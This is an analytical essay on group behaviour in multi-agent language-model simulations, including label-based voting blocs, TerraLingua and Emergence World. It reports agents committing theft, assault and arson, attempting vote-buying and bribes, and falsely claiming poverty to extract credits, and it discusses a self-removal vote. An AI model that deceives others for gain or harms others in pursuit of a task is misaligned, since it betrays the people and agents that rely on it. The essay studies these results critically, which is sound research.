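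These results come closer to factions than anything in Project Sid or *Artificial Leviathan*. The experimenters introduced the labels but did not ask any agent to vote by label. The grouping appears in both votes and words, is much stronger than a null model predicts, and makes the whole group less successful.

Labelled groups took longer to reach decisions than unlabelled groups, which counts against the alternative explanation that labels only helped agents to coordinate. An election needs a candidate on whom many agents can agree, and numbered agents are hard to tell apart. A proposal such as "Let's all back a Gemma agent" narrows the choice, so if coordination were the labels' only effect, labelled groups should have decided sooner.

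The games may also have been less neutral than their designers intended. Agents in Exclusion are told "You WIN the game" if few enough agents remain, but the prompt leaves unclear whether a removed agent still wins, so an agent could easily read the game as a contest for survival. The target size equalled the size of the smallest family, so in an evenly divided group the agents sharing a label were exactly as many as the game allowed to remain. One agent with a Gemma label proposed a target because it would cut GPT from three agents to two while "keeping all other factions at 3", as a player might if it wanted its own side to be the last one left. If many agents read the game this way, their voting blocs were coalitions seeking a reward for survival that the game did not offer. This would also help explain why the split was stronger in Exclusion than in Leader Election.

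The Leader Election prompt has a milder version of the problem. It makes the leader the group's only channel to humans and asks agents who should "represent" them, which may suggest constituencies with rival interests.

Grouping by label in a third task is harder to explain as a fight for survival. Del Giudice and colleagues had groups of 9 and 12 agents elect a leader whose answer to a difficult science question became the group's answer. Agents again grouped by label, with scores of 0.28 to 0.40 for true labels. The share of correct answers fell from 82% to 75% in groups of 9 and from 72% to 64% in groups of 12. In one run, a Qwen agent had the right answer but voted for another Qwen agent that had a wrong one, reasoning that "Qwen models are usually reliable". A round later it adopted the wrong answer, which the group eventually submitted. The agent treated the label as a sign of competence,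 so its favouritism was not necessarily loyalty. That reasoning would make less sense for a colour label, but the colour experiments covered only the two games.

Changing the labels altered the agents' behaviour while the payoffs stayed the same, as expected if the agents were role-playing rather than seeking an advantage. Similarly, the psychologist Henri Tajfel showed in 1970 that people favour members of their own group even when the groups are arbitrary. The models' training data presumably contains many descriptions of that finding and far more stories about teams, so the agents may be continuing a familiar pattern, though the effect on agents that lose votes because of their label is much the same whatever the cause.

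The experiments used fairly small open-weight models, and larger ones may behave differently. The split still appeared without Gemma, though it was usually weaker, so it did not come from one model family alone. In simulated worlds that mix models, such as Emergence World, if the agents know which model each of them runs on, a division between models could come from the names rather than from any difference in how the models behave.

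### Stubborn minorities

A division can also begin with a few agents that refuse to go along with the rest. The game mentioned earlier, in which pairs of agents try to pick the same letter, comes from *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). One experiment started with populations that had settled on one of two letters, Q or M. The researchers then introduced committed agents that always played the other letter, and looked for the smallest group of them that could convert everyone else.

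| Model | Agents | Bloc needed to overturn M | Bloc needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

A similar experiment with people found a threshold of about 25%. Only Claude came close to that figure for both letters. The Llama 2 bloc that overturned M was a majority. The zero for Llama 3.1 means its populations abandoned Q without any committed agents.

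M was harder to overturn because the models favoured it once they had some history. A Llama 3.1 agent was about equally likely to choose either letter on its first move. After failing with M and then with Q, it returned to M 85% of the time, but after failing with Q and then with M, it returned to Q only 45% of the time. Small differences like this added up, and all 40 Llama 3.1 populations that started from scratch settled on M.

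The payoffs alone do not explain why a minority could win. A match earns 100 points and a mismatch loses 50, so if a share s of an agent's partners play M, playing M earns 150s − 50 points on average and playing Q earns 100 − 150s. M is the better choice only when s is above one half, so an agent that knew the whole population would stay with Q against a bloc of 21%. But these agents remembered only their last five encounters, or three for Llama 3, and their prompt did not mention a population. With a bloc of 21%, about 7% of agents would have met committed agents in at least three of their last five games. If they switch, others meet M more often and may switch too, so agents that are trying to match their partners can overturn a convention that was serving them well.

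If the bloc is too small, the committed agents keep playing their letter while most of the others still play the old one. A network linking agents that make matching choices might then show two camps. The smaller camp exists only because its members follow a fixed rule, and none of them favours another member. The ordinary agents do not oppose the bloc, since they have no information about it.

Later work makes any single threshold look doubtful. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found that the size of the bloc needed to change a convention depends on the two conventions, the model and the size of the population, and levels off in large populations. For one pair of words and a DeepSeek model, 3% was enough in one direction, while the reverse change took more than 63%. In some of the 2026 opinion experiments by De Marzo and colleagues, the group kept its new majority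 after the stubborn agents had gone, although no agent remembered them.

### Failing to agree and taking sides

Group size can have opposite effects in different experiments. In De Marzo's first study, larger groups found it harder to agree. In the letter game, populations of up to 200 agents reached agreement in about as many rounds as small ones. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, simulated much larger populations using choice probabilities extracted from the models. As populations grew, the winner between two words became more predictable, and only a few combinations of model and words failed to converge. The amount each agent has to read probably explains part of the contrast. An agent in De Marzo's study reads a list that grows with the group, while an agent in the letter game meets one partner at a time,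 whatever the group's size.

Agents could not take sides in either design because they could not tell who was on which side. De Marzo's agents saw random names that they could not remember, and players of the letter game had anonymous partners. When those populations stayed divided, the cause was noise, a short time limit or a bloc with fixed answers. These results show when a society will fail to agree on a common rule, but a society can lack a common rule without containing factions.

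Preference for a group means giving the same vote or message more weight when it comes from a member. Del Giudice and colleagues tested something close to this in groups of 12 by calculating how probable an agent's model found each of the other agents' votes, given what the agent had read before voting. When labels were visible, the model gave higher probability to votes from agents with the same label. When the labels were false, it still favored votes from agents who shared the label rather than those from its true family. In a separate test, models also gave higher probability to messages written by their own family, but this difference was small and depended on the true family rather than the label, so shared writing style cannot explain the split.

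The label study therefore shows that agents prefer their own group, but not that this preference benefits its members. The next step would be to give all the agents with one label a bonus whenever one of them became leader. If they were seeking advantage, the split should widen as the bonus grew. They should also stop voting for their own label if the bonus instead went to agents that elected a leader with a different one. Agents that kept voting for their own label and lost the bonus would be a faction but not a coalition.

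## Alliances and leaders logged in TerraLingua

Unlike agents in the label experiments, those in *TerraLingua*, a simulated world built at Cognizant AI Lab, can starve. They also die of old age and leave texts behind for later generations. The researchers had a second language model search the logs for alliances, leaders, attacks and votes, using a fixed list of tags. The tags make it possible to compare runs, which a few anecdotes would not, but several of them depend on what agents announce.

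### Life on the grid

A run starts with 20 agents scattered over a grid of 50 by 50 squares whose opposite edges join. Each agent has 50 units of energy and at most 100 turns to live. It loses one unit a turn, gains energy by stepping onto food, and dies when its energy or its time runs out. Having a child uses 50 units, and the parent can give the child more. In one printed example, every item of food provides 10 units, so an agent would have to eat about ten items to live its full 100 turns and have one child. Only births replace the dead, and a run ends after 3,000 turns or when no agents are left.

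An agent can give energy to another agent in view or take up to all of that agent's energy. The victim cannot block the theft. Either action uses a turn, but giving also reduces the giver's own energy.

Agents in TerraLingua can form alliances, appoint leaders and vote only through words, because there are no specific actions for these. They can send messages to nearby agents or write artifacts, which are texts that stay on a square or move with whoever picks them up. An artifact can outlast its author, and other agents can edit or destroy it.

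All the agents ran on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a fairly small open-weight model. Under their prompt, they had no set goal and could explore, survive, cooperate, compete or fight. The prompt also included each agent's scores for traits such as agreeableness, honesty and dominance, which its children inherited with random changes. The researchers included honesty and dominance partly to offset the models' habit of cooperating. Some would-be rulers therefore had prompts that made them dominant. An agent called being2, for example, had a dominance score of 0.87 on a scale from −1 to 1, described in the prompt as assertive, controlling and inclined to lead. It was also very disagreeable, and it spent its first two turns stealing from a neighbour.

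### How the tags work

The labeller, which the researchers call the AI Anthropologist, is Claude Sonnet 4.5. It reads the logs after a run and cannot affect the agents. Before it starts, a program sorts the agents into communities by giving each pair points for contact:

- 0.1 for a sighting
- 0.5 for a message
- 1 for a gift of energy
- 5 for exchanging an artifact
- 10 for being parent and child
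- −1 for a theft

The program then ignores the minus signs, so that enemies count as connected too. But if it adds the points first, as the description suggests, friendly and hostile contact can cancel out. Early in one run, being11 and being14 robbed each other and argued about it. Their six printed messages are worth +3 in total, and they imply at least three thefts, worth −3 in total. These points cancel out, so apart from sightings, the program would count the two as unconnected.

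A family tie counts as much as ten gifts, so many communities are probably extended families. A community can also include agents that never lived at the same time, because the points cover the whole run. The labeller's instructions warn that members of a community are not necessarily friends.

The labeller then reads each community's combined log and applies tags. The first six tags below mark single events, and the last two mark lasting patterns.

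| Tag | Definition | Could words alone earn it? |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition formed | "Two or more agents explicitly declare alliance or agreement" | Yes |
| Coalition broken | "Explicit dissolution or betrayal of a coalition" | Yes |
| Leader declared | "An agent explicitly assumes leadership and others accept to follow" | Yes, if others say they accept |
| Leader challenged | "An explicit challenge to an agent's leadership or dominant role" | Yes |
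| Coordinated attack | "Multiple agents target the same victim within a narrow timestep" | Probably not |
| Voting | "Agents vote to take a group decision at a given timestep" | Yes |
| Coalition maintenance | "Ongoing alliance upkeep with repeated supportive actions or defenses" | Probably not |
| Dominance hierarchy | "Sustained patterns of deference or authority reinforcing one agent's leadership over others" | Yes |

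Every tag needs an exact quotation from the log and a confidence score of at least 3 out of 10. A tag for a lasting pattern needs quotations from two different turns. In a second pass, the model audits the tags against the log and can approve, revise or discard each one. For a coalition tag, it has to check that several agents coordinated.

These safeguards make it hard for the labeller to invent an alliance outright. They protect less well against dramatic language, because a grand declaration is easy to quote. The second pass may not help much with this, since the same model is likely to pick out the same lines. The researchers acknowledge that the labeller can misclassify events, and they mention comparing its analyses with human assessments but report no rate of agreement.

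A separate set of tags for individual agents relies even more on what agents say. The labeller must quote a message or an artifact, and leave out anything it cannot support this way. When being2 robbed its neighbour of 20 units on its second turn, it sent no message, so under a strict reading the theft would count only if somebody mentioned it. The rules for groups are better on this point because they allow quotations from any part of the log, including the record of actions.

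### More food, longer memory and unreadable texts

The researchers ran eight versions of the world five times each, for a total of 40 runs. The table shows six of the versions. In one of the other two, agents had no personality traits, and in the other, they spent 10 units on each artifact.

| Version | Difference from the core version | Average length in turns |
|---|---|---|
| Core | None: scarce food, one turn of history | 1,671 |
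| Long memory | Agents see the last 20 turns | 755 |
| Abundance | Plentiful food, and agents see the last 20 turns | 419 |
| Inert | Agents can write artifacts but not read them | 2,251 |
| No motivation | The prompt omits the remarks about choosing goals | 1,590 |
| Creative | The prompt urges agents to create and innovate | 108 |

The written results describe coalitions through examples and give no rates for coalitions, declared leaders or votes. In one example of an explicit coalition, an agent greets being11 and being8 and says it is ready to collaborate and explore. On its own, this message is an offer from one agent, but the definition requires at least two agents to declare an agreement.

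Groups in the Abundance runs had the highest rates of tags for dominance (0.367), aggression (0.33), territorial conflict (0.233) and punishment (0.133). It is hard to tell how common these behaviours were, because the labeller merges similar events into one entry, so ten thefts may count once. The paper also describes the unit in two ways, as entries per agent and as entries per community, so a score of 0.367 could mean roughly one entry for every three agents or one for every three communities.

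The researchers conclude that plentiful food freed agents to defend territory, while moderate scarcity made cooperation more valuable. The Abundance version differs from the core version in both food and memory, so it is fairer to compare it with the Long memory runs. Abundance also had more aggression than the Long memory runs, which supports the conclusion about food, although each version had only five runs. Agents with longer memories gave energy away more often, as expected if they remembered favours, but their populations died out sooner than those in the core runs.

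The record of actions shows that agents took energy from one another far more often in the Inert runs than in any other version, yet the group tags show the most aggression in Abundance. The labeller may have responded to boasting. An agent in an Abundance run announced, "Took 20 energy from being3_offspring6. Continuing to assert dominance in the area." Silent thefts give the labeller less to quote. The thefts in the Inert runs may also have been isolated, and the aggression tag requires sustained hostility. The tags for individual agents do show the most aggression in Inert, at 0.12 against 0.093 for Abundance. Counting thefts per agent, with and without a hostile message, would show how much the labeller depends on words.

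The runs without personality traits could show whether the dominance score produces the leaders. If leaders were just as common in those runs, the score could not be the main cause. The written results report that those runs matched the core version in artifact complexity, but they don't compare leaders or coalitions.

On average, 41% of the agents in a community read a given artifact produced there, compared with 6% of outsiders. This gap doesn't necessarily mean that agents favour members of their own group. An agent must stand on an artifact's square or carry it to read it, so neighbours will read the same texts whether or not they prefer one another. Exchanging artifacts also helps to define the communities in the first place.

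### One alliance from greeting to gifts

Cognizant's *TerraLingua Is Now Open* (2026) describes an alliance between two agents, being6 and being13, that had no earlier connection.

| Turn | Event | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | being13 leaves a welcome message inviting being6 to explore with it | Words only |
| By 18 | A written Collaboration Agreement commits both to share resources | Words only |
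| 19 | A Collaboration Roadmap sets out regular energy sharing and joint exploration | Words only |
| Next 39 turns | 13 exchanges move a total of 74 units, and neither agent robs the other | Energy |

The agreement alone would be tagged as a coalition formed. The agents later acted on it by giving away energy that they needed to stay alive.

It is less clear that the two agents gained anything from their exchanges. Gifts don't increase the pair's total energy, and each one uses a turn in which the giver could have walked towards food. If each exchange was a single gift, the pair used 13 of their 78 turns on gifts. If both gave about the same amount, each gained little or no energy overall and may have missed food. A gift would still help a partner who was about to starve, but Cognizant doesn't report the agents' energy levels. According to the AI Anthropologist's summary, however, the exchanges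 sustained both agents beyond what either could have achieved alone.

The lack of theft may have helped the two agents more than the gifts did, since either could have emptied the other's store in one turn. However, theft was rare in most versions of the world, so they might have left each other alone without a written agreement. Comparing them with pairs that spent as much time close together but never declared an alliance could help show whether the pact made a difference. Even if it did, the two would be a coalition rather than a faction, because nothing in the account shows them treating outsiders worse.

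### Rival camps and a marker

In another run that Cognizant describes, an agent announced on turn 0 that it owned the territory and that all others must obey. It had no history with anyone yet, so the claim must have come from its prompt, its traits and the model's tendencies. Two rival claims appeared within five turns. By turn 29, a "peace alliance" had written a founding charter that rejected dominance. The labeller identified four members of this alliance and three agents on the opposing side, one of which was there only briefly.

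The two sides fought over an artifact called alliance_marker, which changed hands 31 times. Their fight fits the definition of a faction better than the pact between being6 and being13, because the agents acted against a named opponent and spent turns doing it. But the marker was only a text, and holding it brought no food. Cognizant does not report how many agents took part in the captures, so two persistent rivals could have made most of them.

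For about 70 turns, the agents mostly wrote manifestos and ate and bred little. An agent that ate nothing and received no gifts would have died after 50 turns. Neither side improved its chances of survival, so the agents seem to have been acting out a political drama more than competing for advantage. A dominant agent could have gained by taking energy from its opponents, but the reported conflict was over words.

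In a third case, a community kept up a system of sharing, based on an artifact called CollaborationStrategy01, for more than 35 generations. When an agent spread misleading artifacts and praised individual dominance, others destroyed those artifacts, told everyone to follow the original strategy, and took energy from the disrupter. One of them said it was doing this to discourage disruption.

Cognizant calls this norm enforcement. The agents did act against an opponent, but a punisher in TerraLingua keeps the energy it takes, so it gains as much as a robber would. The stated reason could be sincere or an excuse. It would be more convincing if the agents took more from disrupters than from equally rich neighbours who followed the rules, or if they still punished when the energy they took was lost.

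Agents may also make sacrifices for a belief that harms them all. In one run, a vague warning about unknown dangers grew over 35 turns into the claim that all food was fatal. Agents gave one another energy to issue more warnings, which shows that they were acting on the claim, and the population starved with food all around it.

The artifact "command beacon", which ordered all beings to report to (0,6), is weaker evidence of a leader than it appears, because agents in TerraLingua have no shared map coordinates. Each agent counts squares from where it stands, so (0,6) means six squares north of the reader and changes with every step. An agent that read the order where its author wrote it could work out the intended square, but one that carried the text elsewhere would find a different square. Texts in favour of freedom followed, and then another demand for obedience. This exchange ran from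 turn 2,603 to turn 2,790, nearly twice an agent's longest possible life, so the agent that began it cannot have written the last text. Later agents may have continued the quarrel after reading the artifacts, without having a ruler to obey or resist.

### Declared and silent alliances

A count of declared alliances can be higher or lower than the number of real coalitions. The labeller applies the coalition tag to agents that promise to cooperate, even if they then abandon the agreement. It does not apply the tag to two agents that feed each other for 40 turns without mentioning a partnership, although it could record their behaviour as reciprocity.

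TerraLingua's log has the data for a better count of alliances, because it records every transfer of energy as well as every message. An analyst could measure what share of declared alliances led to gifts or defence within, say, 20 turns. A low share would mean that many declared alliances were only talk. The analyst could also search the transfers for agents that repeatedly helped one another while robbing or refusing others, and measure what share of them had ever declared an alliance. If that share were low, the tag would be missing many undeclared alliances.

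### Factions in the public world

Cognizant opened a shared TerraLingua to the public in July 2026. According to *TerraLingua*, users choose an agent's name, traits, language model and motivational prompt, and can place their own artifacts in the world. Cognizant says no human can enter as an agent, but people can still supply the agents' goals. The first week's conflicts included a theft by an agent named bad_troll, which boasted of robbing a newcomer of 20 units. Its name suggests that it was playing a role.

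Cognizant's *One Week Inside TerraLingua* (2026) traces the largest reported faction to a mock scripture that the company planted, with six commandments about ranking well with language models. Eight agents read the original, and later generations expanded it into more than 2,550 numbered practices. A group of 675 agents that called themselves "Destroyers" then vowed to end the tradition and burned 98.6% of the accumulated text in about 1,200 turns.

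The Destroyers did more than exchange slogans, because they used turns to destroy what other agents had built. But the count of 675 may overstate how many chose to join. In the research version, a parent chooses its child's name, and if the public world works the same way, descendants could inherit a name without choosing it. Shared words can also spread by instruction. Another text in the same world included an instruction for every reader to copy it into whatever they wrote, and it reached 587 artifacts and 128 agents across seven family trees. A better measure of the faction's size would be the number of Destroyers that destroyed a rival text when they could have been collecting food.

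## Five towns run by different models in Emergence World

Every agent in the research version of TerraLingua ran on the same model, so those runs could not show whether agents on different models would treat one another as outsiders. The start-up Emergence AI tried mixing models in *Emergence World*, a May 2026 study of five simulated towns. Each town had ten agents and was due to run for 15 days. Four towns used a single model each: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini. The fifth mixed all four. The press described two of its Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, as lovers who set fire to their town.

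### The rules of the town

The same ten characters live in every town, each with a job described in its prompt. Flora is a resource strategist, Mira a behaviour analyst, Kade a risk researcher and Lovely a "community anchor" who keeps the town's history. The characters move between more than 40 places and have over 120 tools, which are the actions the software lets them take. About 30 tools are always available. Others appear only in certain places or situations, so a character has to go to the town hall to vote and to the police station to file a complaint.

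An agent's energy falls constantly, and the agent dies if it reaches zero. Agents spend credits to restore their energy at home. They start with three credits each and earn more at regular contests, where they present their achievements and vote on who deserves a grant. Agents can also give credits away or steal them. A thief takes everything the victim has, up to ten credits.

Another need, influence, rises when an agent gets a law passed, writes a good blog post or does something physical to another agent. The prompt lists punching and intimidating alongside kissing, flirting and hugging, then warns that physical violence is criminal. The description of the arson tool calls it an extreme crime and tells agents to "use it only if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos." This wording comes close to inviting role-play, because a model that follows it will consider whether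 a fire suits its character rather than what the fire would achieve.

An agent can label its relationship with another agent using a term from a fixed list of 20, such as collaborator, rival, best friend or romantic partner. The software stores each relationship with a level of trust and a reason, and adds them to the agent's prompt every turn under headings such as "Close Bonds" and "Tensions". An agent is therefore reminded of any rival it has declared, whereas agents in Smallville could forget a feud when their memory search missed it.

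Each agent's prompt also includes the name of the model it runs on. The list of other residents shows only their names, locations and rough wealth. Agents therefore do not automatically see the kind of model labels that split groups in the experiments by Del Giudice and colleagues, though they could still tell one another which model they run on.

A proposed law passes if 70% of all agents vote for it. The proposer counts as a vote in favour, so in a town of ten a proposal needs six more votes and any four agents can block it. A separate language model, the Town Hall Administrator, carries out the decision, and can amend the constitution, add a tool, or create or remove an agent. Seven agents voting together can therefore kill an eighth, which gives agents a strong reason to form coalitions and to fear those of others.

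### Survival, crime and voting

The reported runs ended very differently:

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Crimes per 100 actions | Votes | New constitutional articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 0 | 332 on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 32 |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | 5.3 | 55–85% in favour | 12 |
| Grok | 0, all dead in about four days | 183 | 4.6 | Few proposals | 0 |
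| GPT-5-mini | 0, all dead within seven days | 2 | 0.4 | None | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 or 237 | About 1.4 on the lower count | The most of any town, about 55% in favour | 15 |

Grok's and Gemini's towns both averaged about 46 crimes a day, though Grok's had the worst reputation of the five. All of Gemini's agents survived, so the crime rate alone cannot explain why Grok's agents died. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes but died because they did not take the actions needed to stay alive. A low crime rate may simply mean that agents do very little to one another.

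Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, described Claude's town as a largely stable democratic society. But the study's researchers called its voting a rubber stamp, because only about seven of the 332 votes went against a proposal. The voting rule probably hid some dissent. A proposal passed automatically once six agents besides the proposer supported it, and Claude's proposals averaged 5.7 votes. Most therefore probably passed before the last three agents voted, so any opposition among those three would not have been recorded.

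The agents' prompt included instructions to weigh pros and cons and not to vote for everything, but ten copies of Claude still agreed almost every time. Agents running on a single model similarly drifted to one side in the opinion experiments of De Marzo and colleagues. Some of the laws also came from ideas the experimenters had put in the prompts. On the first day Flora proposed an "Inaction Tax" to take credits from stagnant agents, and six others voted for it. Flora's job description included the line "The economy should punish inaction and reward impact."

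The mixed town came closest to deadlock. *Emergence World* puts its approval rate near 55%, the level below which the researchers describe a town as gridlocked. The company's blog post, also called *Emergence World*, places the town in the healthier range of 55% to 85%. A proposal with only 55% support would not have passed, yet the town added 15 articles to its constitution, so support must have varied considerably between proposals.

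Two opposed blocs could produce that pattern, but so could ten agents who disagree about different things each time. The approval rate can't distinguish these cases, but individual votes could, because agents in a bloc should keep voting together on unrelated proposals. There are 25,200 ways to assign the four models to the ten agents while keeping the number of agents on each model fixed, enough for a permutation test of whether agents on the same model voted alike. The published analysis does not include this test.

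The researchers also counted how many of the 90 possible directed ties agents had declared at some point. Gemini's town had the most, with 43, or 0.48 of the total. The mixed town reached 0.38, Claude's 0.36 and GPT-5-mini's 0.01, which is a single tie. Rivalries count the same as friendships, so Gemini's town was not necessarily the friendliest. Claude's agents used only five of the 20 labels, while the mixed town used 12. These label counts describe the variety of ties in a whole town. Finding factions would also require knowing who declared which tie to whom, and whether friends of the same agent were friends with each other.

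### Flora and Mira

The pair dominate the mixed town's crime record. These are the tabulated violations:

| Agent | Violent acts | Thefts | Fires | Share of the agent's own actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flora | 77 | 9 | 28 | 7.8% |
| Mira | 66 | 11 | 25 | 3.1% |
| The other eight together | 15 | 4 | 2 | About 0.2% |

Flora and Mira account for 216 of the 237 violations, or 91%. Desmarais (2026), in *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds*, and Emergence AI's blog post both give 352 crimes for the same town. The company does not explain the difference. The higher count may include intimidation, which the README for *Emergence World* lists as a crime measure, while the table's caption names only punches, thefts and arson. But the table does not strictly follow its caption, because the one violent act it lists for Kade was a threat.

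The fire counts are inconsistent. One summary of the logs lists 56 fires for Flora, twice the number in the table. The table's total for the whole town is 55, so someone may have attributed everyone's fires to Flora. If Flora did set 56, the extra 28 would still leave 87 of the missing crimes unexplained. Even if other agents committed all the missing crimes, Flora and Mira would still be responsible for 61% of the total.

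The story of their alliance comes mostly from the press. According to Malwarebytes, they labelled each other romantic partners, became despondent about how the town was governed and burned the town hall, the seaside pier and an office tower. An investment newsletter, Stansberry Research's *The AI Experiment That Ended With Death*, reports that three agents ran out of energy on Day 4 after a change in economic policy, and that Mira called their deaths a "successful purge". It also reports that the town hall and library were burned on Day 5. According to the logs in *Emergence World*, Flora burned three buildings on Day 4 and 12 on Day 12.

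ThePrint reports that Mira later broke with Flora and that other agents drafted an "agent removal act". Mira voted for its own removal and left Flora the message "See you in the permanent archive." In some accounts, this story appears next to the figures for Gemini's town, which also had a Flora and a Mira, but it cannot have happened in the reported run of that town because all ten agents survived.

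The pair fit the definition of a faction if they favoured each other while attacking the rest. Their crimes brought them little. Only 20 of the 216 were thefts, the only kind that earned credits. Violence could raise their influence, but so could hugging, which was legal. Each fire closed a building for four hours. The fires might have helped the pair by frightening voters or stopping a hostile vote at the town hall, but nobody has compared the dates of the fires and the votes.

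The prompts suggested much of what happened. They encouraged every agent to hug, kiss and flirt, and the menu offered the label "romantic partner". Flora's job description suggested using resources to "build loyalty or destabilize rivals". But these instructions were not enough on their own. Anchor, the town's third Gemini agent, was a conflict mediator whose prompt recommended "physical confrontations", yet it committed only three violations. Their declared bond may be what set Flora and Mira apart, since each kept reading about the other in its prompt, but one pair in one run is too little to establish that.

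Their choice of victims would be better evidence. If Flora had attacked the other nine agents at random, about one attack in nine would have hit Mira, with that share rising as other agents died. A much lower share would show that Flora spared its partner. The town's record of credit transfers would allow the same comparison for Flora's gifts.

The vote to remove Mira is the clearest case of other agents acting together against the pair. They had an obvious interest in removing Mira, who had committed 102 violations. But the company's post on *Emergence World* describes Mira's own vote for removal as decisive, so the other agents would have fallen short of the required 70% without it.

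Emergence AI called this the "first recorded instance" of an AI agent choosing to end itself, according to Verdict. Mira described the vote in its diary as "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". The vote had no obvious advantage for Mira. Stories have long ended with a guilty lover accepting death, and the prompt also gave agents a diary and a "soul" in which to record their deepest beliefs. Role-play is therefore a more likely explanation than strategy, but Mira still lost its place in the town.

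### Kade and Lovely

Lovely and Kade, the mixed town's two Claude agents, formed a quieter partnership. On Day 12, Lovely published a statistical analysis of 2,110 recorded actions, which related each agent's aggression to its scientific output. Lovely also wrote down four predictions, with probabilities, to score later. The researchers describe the result as a self-organised research programme of two agents, but the citations are weak evidence for this, since only one of the four earlier residents' papers cited in the post was Kade's.

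They did work together on a letter to Lux, a new agent that the three survivors wanted to create. In the letter, Kade and Lovely argued that a fourth member would make the group more fault-tolerant. A standard result in computing is that, under the usual assumptions, a group needs at least four members to reach agreement if one of them lies. If the 70% rule counts only living agents, a fourth member would also have let a law pass with three votes out of four, whereas a town of three needs all three.

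The Town Hall marked the proposal as implemented, but no agent named Lux ever appeared. The researchers list a claim about Lux among the town's verified falsehoods. At least some of the residents' talk about Lux may have been an honest mistake, since they could rely on the Town Hall's record.

In each of the town's two well-known pairs, both agents ran on the same model, Gemini in one pair and Claude in the other. If two separate pairs were picked at random from the ten agents, both would be single-model pairs about 3.5% of the time. Because observers picked these pairs for being striking, that figure can't be interpreted in the usual way, as evidence that agents prefer partners running their own model. Deaths also limited the choice of partners. When three agents were left alive, Kade had only two possible collaborators.

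There is also little sign that the two Claude agents were a faction. Lovely built a 47-brick monument to residents who had died earlier. These residents all ran on other models, since both Claude agents were still alive. One would not expect a group concerned only with itself to spend time on outsiders in this way. The two may have formed a small coalition to do research and repopulate the town, but there is no baseline showing what either would have achieved alone.

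### Vote-buying and bribes

The transcripts from the Grok town alone contain about 25 offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes, meaning payment for harming or pressuring a third agent. Emergence AI checked the offers against the records of credits, votes and actions. To confirm a purchased vote, it required an explicit offer, a payment and the promised vote. To confirm a bribe, it required a payment followed by the harm it was supposed to buy.

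The researchers report two completed vote trades across the five towns and no completed bribes. In the Grok town, Flora and Genome voted for each other's proposals without exchanging credits. The researchers also count a trade in the mixed town as completed, although they say the recipient never honoured the deal and the buyer's credits were returned with the message "the Signal is not for sale". Attempted bribes failed because the money never arrived or was returned, or because the target voted the other way.

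Agents offered more deals than they completed, so it is risky to infer coalitions from what they write. A model can produce a corrupt offer because political stories contain many of them, and making an offer takes almost no effort. But failed deals do not rule out strategy, because neither side could force the other to perform, and whoever moved first risked being cheated. Credits were scarce and agents needed them to stay alive, so buying a vote was expensive. The one bargain that worked was an exchange of votes, which required no credits, as one might expect if the agents were short of money and looking for allies.

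The timing of the offers could help decide between these readings. A vote matters most when a proposal is one vote short of passing, so strategic agents should concentrate their offers there and stop if the offers keep failing. An agent playing a scheming politician has no reason to follow either pattern. The Grok town lasted only about four days and had few proposals, so it provides little data for this test. The evidence was stronger in the study of managers by Seyedin and colleagues because paying the manager a salary led more models to offer deals.

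Lying about money was more successful as an activity than buying votes, in the sense that agents actually did it. They would claim to have no credits and to be close to shutting down, then ask several others for one credit each, while the ledger showed that they had money. The researchers first had Gemini 2.5 Flash search all 70,489 recorded actions for deception and then checked its findings:

| Town | Flagged | Confirmed lies | Of which false poverty |
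|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 29 | 18 | 18 |
| Mixed | 28 | 12 | 7 |
| Gemini | 16 | 5 | 3 |
| Grok | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Claude's town had no recorded crimes but the most confirmed lies. Eleven of the flags there came from experiments in which agents deliberately spread false claims to see how others would react. The table counts a lie told to five neighbours as five, and all 29 flags came from about six episodes. The towns also ran for different lengths of time, which makes their totals harder to compare. Still, false claims of poverty are the study's best evidence of agents acting for gain, since the liar asks for something it can use each time. This is the opposite of a coalition, because the agent gains while its neighbours lose.

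The first search made many mistakes. It flagged agents who truthfully reported thefts and fires, and it treated offers to buy votes as lies. All four flags against Claude agents in the mixed town were for honest offers of credits for votes. TerraLingua's labeller also classifies events largely from the agents' words, so it could make similar errors, and it had no comparable audit. The audit of the first search has errors too. For the mixed town, the researchers attribute ten confirmed lies to Gemini agents and three to Grok agents, but give a total of 12.

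It is also unclear whether the agents were breaking a rule. The researchers say that every town prohibited deception and hoarding, but the printed constitution and prompts forbid neither, though they do warn against violence, theft and arson. An agent that lied about its credits may never have been told to be honest.

### Whether agents adopt their neighbours' norms

The most influential claim from the study is that an agent's conduct depends on its company. The researchers call this normative drift and compare the rates of violations for each model:

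| Model | Alone | In the mixed town | Agents in the mixed town | Their violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3% | 4.2% | 3 | 219 |
| Grok | 4.6% | 0.4% | 3 | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% | 2 | 5 |
| Claude | 0% | 0.04% | 2 | 3 |

Grok's change is by far the largest. At their old rate, the three Grok agents would have committed about 105 violations in the mixed town, but they committed ten. The researchers suggest that a law-abiding majority restrained them. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers write that the Claude pair kept up their research in the same town despite "continuous exposure to a high-violation majority". The first description is more accurate, since eight of the ten residents committed only a handful of violations each, but it makes it harder to argue that the majority corrupted Claude.

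Retaliation could explain Grok's change without any shared norm. The violence in the Grok town began on the first day, when Blackbox punched Anchor and Anchor punched back within the same minute. About an hour later Flora threatened and robbed Anchor, who threatened Flora in return. In a town where everyone hits back, one punch can lead to many more. When three of the same agents live among calmer neighbours, most of these chains of retaliation never start, even if the agents are as ready to retaliate as before.

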